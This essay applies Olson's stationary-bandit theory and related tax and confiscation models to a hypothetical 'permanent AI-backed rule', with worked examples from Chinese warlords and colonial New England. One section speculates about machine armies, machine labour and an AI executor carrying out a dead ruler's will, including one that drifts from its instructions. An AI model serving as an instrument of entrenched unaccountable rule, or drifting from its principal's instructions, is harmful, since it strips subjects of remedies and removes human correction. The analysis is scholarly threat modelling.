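# Stationary bandits, rulers' time horizons and succession under permanent AI-backed rule

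## Roving bandits, stationary bandits and the idea of permanent rule

The theory of the stationary bandit, from economics and political science, explains why a selfish dictator may keep the peace, build roads and leave his subjects part of what they earn. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) argued that a ruler who expects to hold a country for a long time has reason to promote its prosperity because he shares in it through taxes, while a ruler who expects to lose the country soon does better by plundering it. The theory's predictions therefore depend largely on how long a ruler can count on staying. So far no ruler could count on staying indefinitely, because armies change sides, rivals plot and kings die. Artificial intelligence (AI) might one day weaken those limits, and the theory would then apply to a case that Olson did not have in mind.

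The idea goes back to Edward Banfield's 1958 account of a poor village in southern Italy, which Olson read as a student. A monarchist there told Banfield that monarchy was the best kind of government because the king owns the country and, like the owner of a house, fixes the wiring when it is wrong. The remark offended Olson's democratic convictions, but he could not deny that an owner has a reason to keep his property in good order. He wrote in 1993 that he had only recently worked out how to reconcile this with the case for democracy.

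He replied that the villager had compared the king to the wrong kind of owner. A king resembles someone who owns all the wealth in the country, including its people's capacity to work, and so faces no competition from the house next door. He has an incentive to fix the wiring, but the villager overlooked his incentive to charge a monopoly rent on everything and everyone and to spend the proceeds on palaces and wars.

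### Feng Yu-hsiang and White Wolf

Olson first asked why large societies have kings, or any other source of order. He did not believe that they get it by agreement. In a hunting band of fifty or a hundred people, each family receives a noticeable share of the benefits of peace and can see whether the others are doing their part, so the families can usually reach an agreement without a ruler. In a population of a million, a person who tries to restore order bears all of the risk and receives about a millionth of the benefit, so few people will try. Olson knew of no large society that had established peace through an agreement among its members, yet most large societies have avoided anarchy.

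Olson came upon an explanation by chance in James Sheridan's 1966 book on Feng Yu-hsiang (now usually spelled Feng Yuxiang), one of the generals who divided China among themselves after 1916. These warlords conquered territory, appointed themselves its lords, taxed the population heavily and kept much of the money. Feng stood out for using his army against bandits, and Olson credited him with defeating the sizeable force of a roving bandit, White Wolf. Most people in Feng's domain apparently much preferred him to the bandits. This seems odd, because a gang robs a village and leaves, whereas a warlord keeps robbing it for as long as he is there.

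Olson solved the puzzle by looking at what each kind of thief has reason to leave behind. A roving bandit robs and moves on. He takes everything because the next gang would take whatever he left, and villagers who expect gangs have little reason to save or build. A stationary bandit holds a territory and robs it regularly through taxes. He keeps other thieves out because they would reduce his income, and he takes only part of what people produce because people who keep the rest will produce more for him to tax. A roving bandit who understands this will settle down and rule. Olson called this "the first blessing of the invisible hand", after Adam Smith's metaphor for self-interest that unintentionally benefits others.

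The stationary bandit, unlike the roving one, has an encompassing interest, which is a stake in a society's total income large enough that he gains from making the society more productive. An autocrat who collects a third of every increase in national income has such a stake. A lobby whose members account for less than one per cent of the country's earning capacity does not, and it can profit from measures that cost the country far more than the lobby gains. An encompassing interest doesn't require the ruler to feel any affection for the people who earn the income. Olson compared the ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, and thought it misleading to compare him to a wolf that preys on elk.

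Olson's Chinese example is weaker than he suggests, because it cannot show a stationary bandit driving a roving one off his land. White Wolf was the nickname of Bai Lang, a onetime farm labourer and soldier from Henan province. According to The China Project's *White Wolf* (2022), he had a few dozen men early in 1912 and more than 20,000 across five provinces at his peak, and he died in August 1914. The warlord period began two years later. Feng fought him in July 1914, but as a brigade commander in the central government's army, with no domain of his own to protect.

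White Wolf also differed from the pure plunderer of the definition. The China Project records stories that he gave grain to the hungry and 2,000 taels of silver for a village school's books. He ordered his men to spare labourers and artisans in an attack in Anhui province that killed more than 500 people, mostly officials, landlords, merchants and money-lenders. This reputation brought him recruits, so even a bandit on the move may gain from restraint. His support shrank as he moved farther from western Henan, and in Gansu, at the far end of his march, his troops massacred Muslims at Taozhou. It would fit Olson's theory for a bandit to treat people worse the less he expects to see them again, but religious hatred explains the massacre at least as well.

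Whoever beat White Wolf, the argument requires that people did better under settled warlords than without them, and there is some evidence that they did. A study of Chinese counties, *Do “stationary Bandits” Promote Economic Growth?*, found that counties with at least one warlord garrison grew faster between 1916 and 1927 than counties with none. Growing counties might have attracted warlords, so the study also predicted where warlords would settle from where the old empire had earlier stationed its modern troops. The result held, although this check would still mislead if the empire had put its soldiers in places with better prospects. A garrison also shows only that a warlord had settled in a county, and is weak evidence of how long he expected to keep it.

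### How far ahead a ruler looks

A bandit who settles in one place may still plunder it. *A Tale of Two Warlords* (Portwood and Dunn, 2014) compares Feng with Zhang Zongchang, who governed Shandong province from 1925 to 1928 and lived off it. In those three years he and his soldiers wrecked its economy. He issued so much provincial currency that it became nearly worthless, and by 1927 the school system had collapsed for lack of money. Olson expected such conduct from a ruler who thinks only of getting through the next year. He wrote that an autocrat with no reason to care about the society's future output has the incentives of a roving bandit and becomes one.

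A ruler's time horizon is how far ahead he looks when weighing the consequences of a choice. It depends partly on the hazard of losing power, which is the chance per year that a ruler still in office loses it, whether through a coup, a revolt, a defeat or his own death. If the hazard stays at one in ten, he will last about ten more years on average. An irrigation canal that takes fifteen years to repay its cost will then seem to him to benefit mainly his successor, and seizing a merchant's warehouse tomorrow will look better than the taxes the merchant might pay over the following decades.

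The horizon also depends on patience. Economists measure impatience by a discount rate, the yearly rate at which a person values later gains less than present ones. Here the rate excludes the risk of losing office, which the hazard already covers. A ruler with a discount rate of five per cent is indifferent between 100 coins today and 105 next year, even if he is certain to receive them. Insecurity and impatience are easy to confuse because either can lead a ruler to neglect the canal. A king in no danger will neglect it if he wants his pleasures now, and a patient general will neglect it if he expects his colonels to kill him. A better bodyguard can fix only the general's neglect, because removing threats does not make an impatient ruler patient.

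Concern for heirs can lead a ruler to plan beyond his own death, which is why Olson thought subjects had good reason to want a dynasty. War can shorten a ruler's horizon even when he is sure of keeping power somewhere, if he does not know which provinces he will still hold next year. Olson made this point in a footnote, and it fits his own example, Feng, better than the main text does. Feng rarely held any place for long. He was in Shaanxi in 1921, seized Beijing in 1924, lost it in 1926 and retreated to the northwest.

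By that reckoning, Feng should have plundered much as Zhang did. Portwood and Dunn instead describe highly disciplined troops who paid for what they requisitioned and rarely abused civilians. Part of the reason may have been a different kind of self-interest, since good discipline kept his army together. Feng was also a Methodist convert and a nationalist who had his soldiers taught both creeds, and he had views about how a general ought to govern. His case suggests that a ruler's time horizon alone matters less than Olson's model implies, and that beliefs can restrain a ruler whose position is insecure. Presumably they can also lead a secure ruler to govern badly.

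### Permanent AI-backed rule

Permanent AI-backed rule is a hypothetical case in which AI removes most threats to a ruler's tenure, including death and disloyal heirs. Every current dictator is mortal and depends on people who could refuse an order and on the work of people he taxes or employs. The hypothetical regime would combine force that needs no human supporters, production that needs no human labour, and a decision-maker who does not die or has a faithful replacement. These three features are separable, and each affects a different part of Olson's argument.

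Force without human supporters means that machines do what soldiers, police and informers do now, and that they obey the ruler. The warlord years show the disloyalty he would avoid. The Spectator (1914) reported in May that the ill-paid government troops marching out against White Wolf were as likely to join him as to fight him. Portwood and Dunn relate that in the 1920s generals sent bags of silver dollars to enemy officers to get them to change sides. The warlord Wu Peifu complained that "betraying one's leader has become as natural as eating breakfast", and Feng then betrayed him. Feng had to use pay, food, hymns and patriotic plays to keep his own men loyal. Machines that could not defect would lower the ruler's hazard of losing power where it is greatest, among his own forces. By Olson's reasoning, the mass of subjects seldom rises merely because a revolt would make it better off, since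 each subject who joins bears the risk and gets a tiny share of the benefit. Machines would not by themselves protect the ruler from a foreign power with better ones.

Replacing all human labour would require artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human, together with enough robots for the physical jobs. In Olson's account, a stationary bandit protects his subjects because they are a source of tax payments. A ruler whose income came from machines would keep his encompassing interest, his stake in the country's total output, and might invest in it carefully. But the share of that output which depended on his subjects would fall towards nothing, and he would no longer need them for income.

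The remaining part concerns who decides. Either the ruler himself goes on living, or an AI executor, meaning an AI system that carries out his instructions or values, takes over after he has died or stepped back. This would extend the time horizon beyond a human life. It might also settle the question of succession, which autocracies handle badly because nobody in them has the independent power to choose the next ruler and enforce the choice. The executor would have to be faithful, because one that drifted from its instructions would in effect be a new ruler acting in the old one's name.

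Whether AI could supply any of this is a separate question, but it seems more likely to supply some parts than all of them. A dictator with a machine army, human taxpayers and a normal lifespan would have little to fear from a military coup, but he would still need his subjects' work and still wonder who would succeed him. A dictator with an AI executor and a human army would have settled who gives orders after his death, but not whether anyone would obey them. In a country with a machine economy and human guards, the ruler would no longer need ordinary subjects' work but would still depend on his guards.

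How such a ruler would treat his subjects is a separate question from whether he would use his security to make change practically impossible. Olson's theory directly addresses the first question, which covers how much he would take from his subjects, what he would provide, and whether he would leave them alive and unharmed once he could do without them. On the second question, a regime freeze would fix who rules and by what procedure, and an ideology freeze would fix the values or doctrine that the regime pursues. Neither freeze guarantees the other. The Tudors kept the English throne in one family while the official religion changed several times, and the Soviet Communist Party kept its doctrine through a series of leaders.

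The theory helps much less with freezing, because it assumes a ruler who wants revenue. The economist Tyler Cowen objected in Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) that much of the argument treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, and he named Stalin and Mao as rulers who did not fit. Olson had conceded some of this. He called rational self-interest a caricature of human motives, and he thought most of the social cost of autocrats came from their appetite for military power, prestige and larger domains. A ruler who wants money has no strong reason to care what his country believes a century after his death, but one who wants a faith or a revolution to triumph may care about that more than anything else, and he could treat his subjects well or badly to secure it.

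## Why a settled ruler limits his taxes and pays for public goods

A ruler who wants only revenue is easier to analyse than one who wants a faith or a revolution to triumph, because an economist can calculate his best choices. Olson analysed such a ruler in words in 1993, then worked out the mathematics with the economist Martin McGuire. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) models a ruler who chooses a tax rate and how much to spend on public goods, such as peace, courts and roads, which benefit people throughout the country whether or not they paid for them.

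### The tax rate

A tax takes part of what people produce and discourages them from producing as much. A farmer who will lose half his harvest may leave his worst field unsown. Economists call the missing harvest a deadweight loss, because neither the farmer nor the ruler gets it. The ruler collects nothing at a tax rate of zero, and nothing at 100 per cent because nobody has a reason to work, so some rate in between brings in the most. Olson credited the economist Joseph Schumpeter with stating this clearly, and thought the medieval historian Ibn Khaldun had sensed it centuries earlier.

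Suppose that a country's output is (1 − t) × 20√G, where t is the tax rate and G is the ruler's spending on public goods, measured in the same units as output. Potential output, which people would produce if taxes discouraged nobody, is 20√G. Each further unit of public spending adds less to it than the one before, and without any public spending there is no output, a crude representation of anarchy. The term (1 − t) is the share of potential output that remains after taxes discourage production, so a 10 per cent tax reduces output to 90 per cent of its potential. Real taxpayers may respond less sharply, but this form keeps the arithmetic simple. McGuire (2001), in *Failures in Governance*, used the same formula with 64 in place of 20.

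The ruler collects t × (1 − t) × 20√G. Whatever he spends on public goods, he collects most when t × (1 − t) is largest. That happens at t = 1/2, where it equals 0.25. At a rate of 40 or 60 per cent it is 0.24, and at 25 or 75 per cent it is about 0.19. He therefore takes half. Even a greedier ruler would not take more, because a higher rate would reduce his revenue.

The rate that brings the ruler the most revenue depends on how strongly people respond to taxes. If their response were about twice as strong, with (1 − t)² in place of (1 − t), that rate would be one third. An equally selfish ruler will therefore set a lower rate for subjects who can easily hide their grain or work less.

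Olson believed that the largest autocracies in Western history had raised taxes about as far as they could. He cited the Bourbon kings of France just before the Revolution, the Habsburg kings of Spain and the late Roman Empire. He gave no figures, and a king may collect all he can without reaching the rate at which higher taxes would shrink his revenue. The French crown largely exempted nobles and clergy from its main direct tax, the taille, so these exemptions may have limited its revenue before taxes discouraged producers enough to do so.

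### The reciprocal rule

At a tax rate of one half, the ruler receives half of any increase in national income. That share measures how encompassing his interest is. But he bears the full cost of public spending, because he could have kept the money. He therefore spends on roads until the last unit spent raises national income by exactly two units, one of which he gets back in taxes.

Olson's general rule is that the ruler spends on public goods until the last unit spent raises national income by one divided by his share of that income. A ruler who receives a third stops when the last unit adds three. Subjects who are hard to tax pay a lower rate, but the rule implies that their ruler has less reason to build them roads, because he gains less from their prosperity.

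At a tax rate of one half, output in the example is 10√G, so an extra unit of public spending adds 5/√G to output. The ruler collects half of that, so he raises spending until an extra unit adds two to output. This happens when √G is 2.5, so he spends 6.25. Output is then 25, of which he collects 12.5 in taxes and his subjects keep 12.5. After paying for the public goods, he has 6.25 left. The table holds the tax rate at one half and varies only the spending.

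| Public spending | Output | Taxes | Ruler keeps | Subjects keep | Output minus public spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| 6.25 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 12.5 | 18.75 |
| 9 | 30 | 15 | 6 | 15 | 21 |
| 16 | 40 | 20 | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 36 | 60 | 30 | −6 | 30 | 24 |

Raising public spending from 6.25 to 9 would cost the ruler 2.75 and bring him only 2.5 in extra taxes, so he declines, even though his subjects would gain 2.5. At this tax rate, the country as a whole does best with spending of 25, where the last unit spent adds one unit to output. But the ruler would then have to spend everything he collected, so he stops at 6.25, which leaves his subjects with half the income they would have had at 25.

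They still have 12.5, whereas with no public goods they would have nothing. Olson's case for the settled bandit rests mostly on this comparison. He thought the gains from even a minimal degree of order were "colossal", but the example shows gains that large only because its formula makes all production depend on the ruler. If villagers can grow food and settle quarrels without him, he adds less than the formula suggests, while his taxes cost them just as much.

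The ruler also has to keep other thieves out, including his own officials. McGuire worked through a case in which tax collectors take as much for themselves as they hand to the treasury. With the numbers used here, the ruler's best official rate falls to a quarter, so his subjects still lose half their income, a quarter to him and a quarter to the collectors. By the reciprocal rule, he then spends only about 1.6 on public goods. Output falls from 25 to 12.5, and what the subjects keep falls from 12.5 to 6.25. This happens even though the share of income taken has not risen, because the ruler, the only person with a reason to pay for public goods, now has a smaller stake in output.

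### The owner of everything

The example helps explain why Olson called the village monarchist's comparison between a king and a house-owner "profoundly misleading". Even if one person owned every house in the country, people could still live in fewer rooms and spend their wages on other things. A king who in effect also owns their ability to work can charge them for earning anything at all. They can avoid the charge only by producing less or leaving the country.

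A monopoly rent is the extra amount that a sole owner can charge. In the example, the subjects pay 12.5 for public goods that cost 6.25, and the ruler keeps the difference as rent. The subjects also lose output because the tax discourages production. Without that effect, they would produce 50 instead of 25 with the same public goods.

By Olson's own reciprocal rule, an absolute ruler has less incentive than a house-owner to repair what needs repairing, although Olson conceded that the ruler has as much. A landlord will spend 100 coins on new wiring if it lets him charge 150 more in rent, because he receives the whole increase. A king who taxes at one half would get back only 75 coins from a 100-coin repair that raised his subjects' income by 150, so he would not make it. At that tax rate, he makes only repairs that raise their income by at least twice the cost.

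The subjects could try to pay for the neglected repairs themselves. In *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, Azfar and McGuire (2001) asked what would happen if an autocrat let a province elect a government with the power to tax and build. They found that a local government which cared only about its citizens would do neither. Suppose that, in the example, it adds one percentage point of tax and spends the proceeds on roads. The roads add about as much to output as the new tax discourages, so output stays at almost exactly 25. But the subjects now pay 51 per cent of it instead of 50, and what they keep falls from 12.5 to about 12.2. The autocrat already taxes so heavily that a further tax would leave the subjects worse off, though Azfar and McGuire allowed an exception for a local government that is much better than the centre at providing certain public goods.

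The ruler can spend his surplus of 6.25 as he likes. Olson's main example of the appetite for armies and prestige was the Soviet Union, whose dictators spent a large share of its output on them. He held that Stalin had found a way to take a larger share than any earlier kind of regime. Roughly, the state kept basic pay very low and paid well for extra output, so people still worked hard even though they kept little of what they produced. The ruler's share is therefore not naturally limited to half of output. A ruler who can extract income without discouraging work will take more, and his subjects can end up poorer even though the country produces more.

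### Why a majority would tax less

A ruling majority also collects taxes, but its members earn wages and profits too, and a high tax reduces those earnings. Suppose the ruling group earns a third of the country's market income and cuts the tax rate from 50 to 40 per cent, leaving public spending at 6.25. Output rises from 25 to 30. Revenue falls only from 12.5 to 12, because it changes little near the rate that brings in the most. An autocrat would not make this cut, because he would lose half a unit. The ruling group loses the same half unit of revenue, but its own earnings after tax rise from about 4.2 to 6. McGuire and Olson proved that a majority in this position, if it pursues its own income sensibly, always redistributes less to itself than an autocrat would.

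They also proved that a group with a large enough share of market income, which they called a "super-encompassing" interest, does not redistribute at all. In the example, a third is enough. Such a group would set the tax rate at 25 per cent and spend all the revenue, about 14, on public goods. Output would be about 56, and the citizens would keep about 42, compared with 12.5 under the autocrat. A unanimous decision by the whole country would produce the same figures. The minority has no power and the group may not care about it, but the group cannot raise the minority's taxes without also reducing its own earnings.

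This restraint is fragile. McGuire examined a government that can set separate taxes for its own people and for a subject population, such as an ethnic minority or an internal colony. Such a government treats the subject population as an autocrat would, charging the tax rate that raises the most revenue and using the reciprocal rule to decide how much to spend on their roads. If the colony brings in enough revenue, the home population pays no tax. The reciprocal rule also implies that a lobby representing one per cent of a democracy's earning capacity will keep seeking favours until the last dollar it gains costs the country a hundred dollars.

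Observed taxes do not obviously fit the theory. In *An Olsonian puzzle*, Eli Dourado compared 162 countries and found that the more democratic ones had larger public sectors. He estimated that, in a country of average wealth, a completely autocratic government would spend about 24.5 per cent of national income and a completely democratic one about 37.5 per cent. The direction was the same when he used tax burdens instead of spending and when he controlled for income per head. In the worked example, by contrast, the autocrat takes half of output and a super-encompassing majority takes a quarter.

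Part of the gap may arise because official budgets miss some of an autocrat's income. He can take it through state companies, monopolies or low prices for farmers' crops, none of which has to appear as tax. But even if his whole surplus were hidden, both governments in the example would appear to spend a quarter of output on public goods, which would not produce the 13-point difference that Dourado found. Much of the rest may be spending on pensions and health care, which voters want for their own sake. McGuire and Olson left this out because they treated public goods only as a means of raising output. A simple comparison across countries also cannot separate the effect of democracy from that of other differences.

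Given these explanations, the claim that majorities have less reason to exploit the people they govern may still hold. The explanations give less support to the claim that autocrats tax as much as they profitably can, since a quarter of national income is well below what many governments collect. The model seems more useful for explaining why a ruler would leave his subjects something than for predicting how much he would leave.

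### What the calculation takes for granted

The ruler in the example never has to wait for his money, because public spending raises output at once. There are also no warehouses or herds for him to seize, only a yearly income to tax. Azfar and McGuire explicitly assume that no government in their model raises its immediate income by confiscating capital at the expense of the future, either because it looks indefinitely far ahead or because the model contains no capital. Olson acknowledged that his own account was somewhat too optimistic, because it assumes that the ruler has an indefinitely long horizon and that his subjects believe he does.

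The calculation also assumes that the ruler wants as much revenue as possible. This fits rulers with different aims, since palaces, a fleet and the conquest of a neighbour's provinces all require money. But a ruler who wants religious conformity may accept less revenue to get it.

The model also assumes that no one threatens the ruler. McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, states explicitly that the king in his version keeps power indefinitely and spends nothing on keeping it. Much recent work starts from the opposite assumption. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, survey research on dictators who choose whatever makes their regime most likely to survive, for example by giving loyalists jobs that need competence. A ruler who fears being overthrown may keep taxes low to avoid riots, which would help to explain Dourado's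 figures. He may also refuse to build a road that would make his subjects richer because rebels could march along it.

Finally, the ruler's income comes from his subjects' work, and they can work less if he taxes them more. In the example, only this keeps the tax rate at one half. The 1996 model held labour fixed and let taxes reduce output directly, whereas in McGuire's 2015 version people choose their own hours. McGuire found that a heavily taxing ruler may then provide more public goods than a gentler government would, to make up for some of the damage he has done to his tax base. If the ruler's income came from machines, he would no longer need people to work for him and would lose this reason for restraint.

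## How expected tenure decides between taxing and confiscating

The ruler in the worked example can only tax what people earn, but a real autocrat can also seize assets such as herds, ships, mills and silver. Olson's rule is that a ruler gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the taxes it will yield during his tenure. A ruler who cares only about the coming year will take nearly anything he can conveniently sell or spend, because few assets yield their whole value in tax within a year.

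### A mill worth 100

Suppose that a mill would sell for 100 and pays 5 a year in tax. The taxes add up to 100 after twenty years, so it might seem that a ruler who expects to last longer than that should leave the mill alone. But he may lose office before the twenty years are up, and he would rather have money now than later anyway. Let h be his hazard of losing power and r his discount rate, and assume that neither changes over time. To him, the future taxes are then worth

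yearly tax / (r + h).

An investor who wants a return of 5 per cent a year will pay 100 for the right to receive 5 a year for ever. The ruler values the mill's taxes in the same way. If r is 3 per cent and h is 2 per cent, he needs a return of 5 per cent, with 3 to make up for waiting and 2 for the chance that someone else will be collecting the tax. The taxes are then worth 100 to him, the same as the mill. At any higher hazard he seizes the mill. A hazard of 2 per cent means an expected tenure of 50 years, so a ruler gains more by taxing than by seizing only if he expects to last longer than that.

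The table shows what the mill's taxes are worth to rulers with different prospects. Each of them could get 100 by seizing it.

| Expected tenure | Hazard per year | Value of taxes if r is 3% | Value of taxes if r is 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 20% | 22 | 19 |
| 12 years | 8.3% | 44 | 35 |
| 25 years | 4% | 71 | 50 |
| 50 years | 2% | 100 | 63 |
| 100 years | 1% | 125 | 71 |
| No risk of losing office | 0% | 167 | 83 |

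A fairly patient ruler who expects to rule for twelve more years values the taxes at 44, so he takes the mill. If he could not lose power, he would value them at 167 and leave the mill alone. The less patient ruler in the last column takes the mill however long he expects to rule, because once r exceeds 5 per cent, the taxes are worth less than 100 even with no risk of losing power.

Under this rule, a ruler leaves an asset alone if its yearly tax, as a share of its value, is greater than r + h. An insecure ruler is therefore more likely to confiscate a lightly taxed asset than a heavily taxed one. If the ruler has a discount rate of 3 per cent and expects twelve more years, the mill is safe only if it pays more than 11.3 a year in tax. Silver in a chest pays no tax, so by this rule every ruler gains by taking it. In 1640 Charles I of England seized the money that merchants had deposited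 in the Tower of London. In *Property Rights Under Administrator-Dictators*, Goldberg and Milchtaich (2013) attribute both this seizure and Charles II's default on a huge government debt in 1672 to the cost of war.

The mill is worth 100 to the ruler only if he can turn it into something he keeps after he loses office. If he seizes it and runs it himself, he loses it along with his office, just as he would have lost the taxes. He can sell it, but buyers may offer less because they suspect that he will seize it again, and this gives the present owner a little protection. If they offer only 60, the ruler seizes the mill only when his hazard is above about 5.3 per cent, which means an expected tenure of less than 19 years.

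Olson applied the same reasoning to debts and money. A king who owes his bankers 100 this year gains 100 by refusing to pay, but loses the future value of being able to borrow. If good credit would have saved him 5 a year, he faces the same choice as with the mill. He can also gain early by debasing the coinage, minting more coins from the same silver and spending them before prices rise. Later, people lend and trade less in a currency they distrust, which leaves less to tax. But a ruler who expects to lose power soon expects his successor to bear most of that loss.

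The political scientist Margaret Levi made rulers' discount rates part of her theory of taxation in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988). Her rulers take as much revenue as they can within three constraints: their bargaining power, the cost of negotiating and enforcing a tax, and how much they discount the future. She treats insecurity as one cause of heavy discounting, so her single rate covers both r and h. Combining them makes no difference to predicting whether a particular king will seize a particular mill, because the formula adds them together anyway, but it matters when predicting the effect of security, because a guarantee of office would remove h and leave r unchanged.

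### What other owners do after a seizure

The example ignores how other owners would react to the seizure. Suppose that the country has ten such mills, which together pay 50 a year in taxes, and that the other nine owners would let theirs fall into ruin if the ruler took one. He would gain 100 once and lose 50 a year. Even if he expected to rule for only three more years, the lost taxes would be worth about 138 to him, more than the 100 he would gain, so he would not take the mill.

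He could, however, take all ten at once. He would gain 1,000, but the lost taxes would also be ten times those of a single mill, so he would again refrain only if he expected to last more than 50 years. Fear among the owners of existing mills therefore does little to restrain a ruler who can seize everything at once. The prospect of new mills restrains him more, because he cannot seize what has not been built. If owners who trust him would build enough to raise his receipts by 2 per cent a year, the break-even hazard rises from 2 to 4 per cent, and he refrains if he expects to last more than 25 years. A ruler who could not fall would then leave the mills alone at any discount rate below 7 per cent, instead of 5. Reputation can therefore restrain a patient ruler, mainly in a country that still has much to build.

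A ruler's reputation also depends on whether people can foresee the end of his rule. Goldberg and Milchtaich studied two rulers of the Dominion of New England, a government without an elected assembly that England imposed on Massachusetts and its neighbours from 1686 to 1689. Joseph Dudley, from a leading colonial family, became president in May 1686. He became a director of a planned land bank, which would lend farmers its own paper money against their land, and his council made the notes legal tender. In December Sir Edmund Andros, a soldier from Guernsey, took over as governor. He declared the colonists' land titles invalid and made owners petition for new ones. Colonists complained of fees of more than £50 to confirm the title to a plot worth less than £200. In July 1688 Andros began to prosecute some of the richest landowners, and four days later the bank's founder announced that his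 partners were withdrawing.

A simple reading of Olson's rule predicts the reverse, because Dudley knew that he would be president only until a governor arrived, while Andros could expect several years in office. Goldberg and Milchtaich answer that the kind of uncertainty matters more than the expected length of time. The governors whom Charles II and James II appointed in the American colonies lasted about five years on average, and only 15 per cent stayed longer than six, so Andros could be nearly sure that the king would recall him within a few years. Dudley expected to remain one of the colony's leading men for life and to pass his position on to his children, so he saw no date at which his influence would end.

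In their model, a known final date can lead a governor to seize land early. Suppose everyone knows that he cannot stay beyond his sixth year. If he is still there in the sixth, he will seize the land, because he has no later years to protect. Landowners foresee this and are reluctant to invest in the fifth year. He then gains little by waiting and risks being recalled before he can seize anything, so he seizes in the fifth. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first. This holds however distant the limit is, provided that the land is worth far more than a single year's gain from investing in it. If he instead has the same chance of staying on each year, no year is known to be the last, and a patient ruler who is likely enough to stay can keep the owners' trust indefinitely.

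Taken strictly, the argument implies, implausibly, that every king without an heir should confiscate on the day of his coronation, because his reign is certain to end within two hundred years. Presumably the unravelling matters most when the final date is near and everyone knows it, as with a governor on a short posting. The New England case also compares only two men, and they differed in more than their prospects. Dudley himself claimed at least 8,731 acres, so he had reason to protect land titles whatever office he expected to hold.

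### The lowest tax that subjects will believe

A ruler who wants people to invest has to convince them that he will tax them at the rate he announces. Grossman and Noh (1988), in *Proprietary Public Finance, Political Competition, and Reputation*, worked out which announced rates people can believe. In their model, people decide how much to produce for sale before the ruler collects the tax, so he could then take all of that output. If he ever does, they expect him to do it again, so they produce nothing more for sale while he rules.

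He will therefore keep a promise only if taking the promised share of every harvest during his rule is worth at least as much to him as taking one whole harvest now. If his chance of staying in power from one harvest to the next is 0.9, he can expect ten harvests, counting the present one, and the lowest tax rate he can credibly promise is 10 per cent. If the chance is 0.4, he can expect fewer than two harvests, and the lowest credible rate is 60 per cent. In general, the lowest credible rate equals his chance of losing power before the next harvest. Grossman and Noh leave out impatience, which would raise the rate further.

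This is the confiscation rule from the subjects' side, since the tax has to be high enough that the ruler prefers it to confiscating. The result can also hurt the ruler. In the earlier example, he would collect most at a rate of one half. A ruler with a survival chance of 0.4 would like to promise that rate, but nobody would believe him. People expect 60 per cent and produce less, so he collects less than he would have at one half. Grossman and Noh call this a "time-consistency trap". Even a ruler who is neither foolish nor greedier than others can end up taxing beyond the point where higher rates reduce his revenue.

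They then let the ruler's survival depend on how well people expect to live under him compared with a rival. This gives him a reason to tax below the rate that raises the most revenue, because a lower rate helps him stay in power. But competition cannot push the rate below the lowest one that people believe he will keep to, so it helps much only where the regime is otherwise stable. Grossman and Noh suggest that some modern democracies tax relatively lightly because they combine stability with effective competition, and that their politicians need not be less selfish than other rulers.

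In Grossman and Noh's model, a ruler who could never fall could easily make a low tax rate credible, but he would have no rival to fear and so no political reason to choose one. He would settle on the revenue-maximising rate. In *A Theory of Kleptocracy with Probabilistic Survival and Reputation* (1990), they conclude that policy will be relatively benevolent if benevolence is both necessary and sufficient for a good chance of survival. In that case, the ruler can lower his risk of losing power by treating people well. A guarantee of office would give him a long horizon even if he treated them badly.

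### A promise that no court can enforce

In these models, nobody can force a ruler to keep his promises, so he keeps them only when he would lose more by breaking them. Olson explained that this follows from the definition of an autocrat, since a ruler whom a court could hold to a promise would not be one. His subjects can only guess at his interests, which may change. If he loses a battle or his only heir, for example, a promise he had reason to keep may no longer be worth keeping. Olson concluded that an autocrat's promises are never completely credible, even when they are sincere.

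Permanence would remove some of these doubts. Subjects who believed the ruler could not fall would no longer expect him to panic and plunder, or worry about the next ruler. If owners think, for example, that there is a one in ten chance each year that a plunderer will come to power and take their mills, they will build only mills that earn about ten percentage points a year more than they would otherwise require. A secure ruler would also have less reason to seize his opponents' property to weaken them. Goldberg and Milchtaich, citing the political scientist Stephen Haber, give this motive as a reason why some long-lasting dictators have been predatory.

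But even a ruler with no fear of losing power could start to discount the future more heavily if he suddenly wanted a war or a new capital. Subjects cannot observe his discount rate, so they would have to infer it from his conduct, and one seizure might be their first evidence of a change. They could respond by producing less, but permanence would not give them a court in which to sue him, and if he were truly permanent they could not replace him. Permanence therefore seems likely to make a patient ruler's promises more believable, while leaving owners with no remedy if they misjudged him.

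Andros's later career suggests that a remedy can protect property even when a ruler's expected tenure stays much the same. He became governor of Virginia in 1692, and the Crown recalled him after six years, so his prospects there were much like those he had had in Massachusetts. This time he faced an elected assembly, and English royal governors had already granted or confirmed the land titles. He found the land records in a deplorable state, had clerks recopy them, and left everyone's property rights unchanged.

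Olson thought that owners needed a government that was strong enough to last and restrained from violating their rights. Permanent rule meets the first condition but not necessarily the second. He wrote that history offered no example of a long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who consistently respected their subjects' property and contracts. In secure democracies, leaders may hold office for less time than the typical autocrat, yet people set up trusts for their great-grandchildren because they expect the courts to outlast any government.

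### Hoppe's case for the king as owner

The economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same incentives. In *The Political Economy of Monarchy and Democracy*, Hoppe (1995) argued that a hereditary monarch owns his government as private property, so he can leave it to his heir, or sell or rent out parts of it and keep the proceeds. An elected leader, in Hoppe's account, is a caretaker who controls the government's resources for a few years but does not own their capital value, meaning what they are worth as a source of future income. Hoppe would prefer to have no state at all, because he regards every state, monarchies included, as an exploiter of private owners.

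A king who seizes the mill gains 100 but makes the rest of his realm less valuable, and he or his heir bears that loss. A caretaker with four years left would collect at most 20 in taxes if he left the mill alone, and his successors would collect the rest, so he has no reason not to seize it. Hoppe added that people watch a king more closely. Almost none of them can hope to join the ruling family, so they see themselves as its potential victims and resist new taxes. Where anyone may rise to office, they are more willing to put up with a government that takes a great deal.

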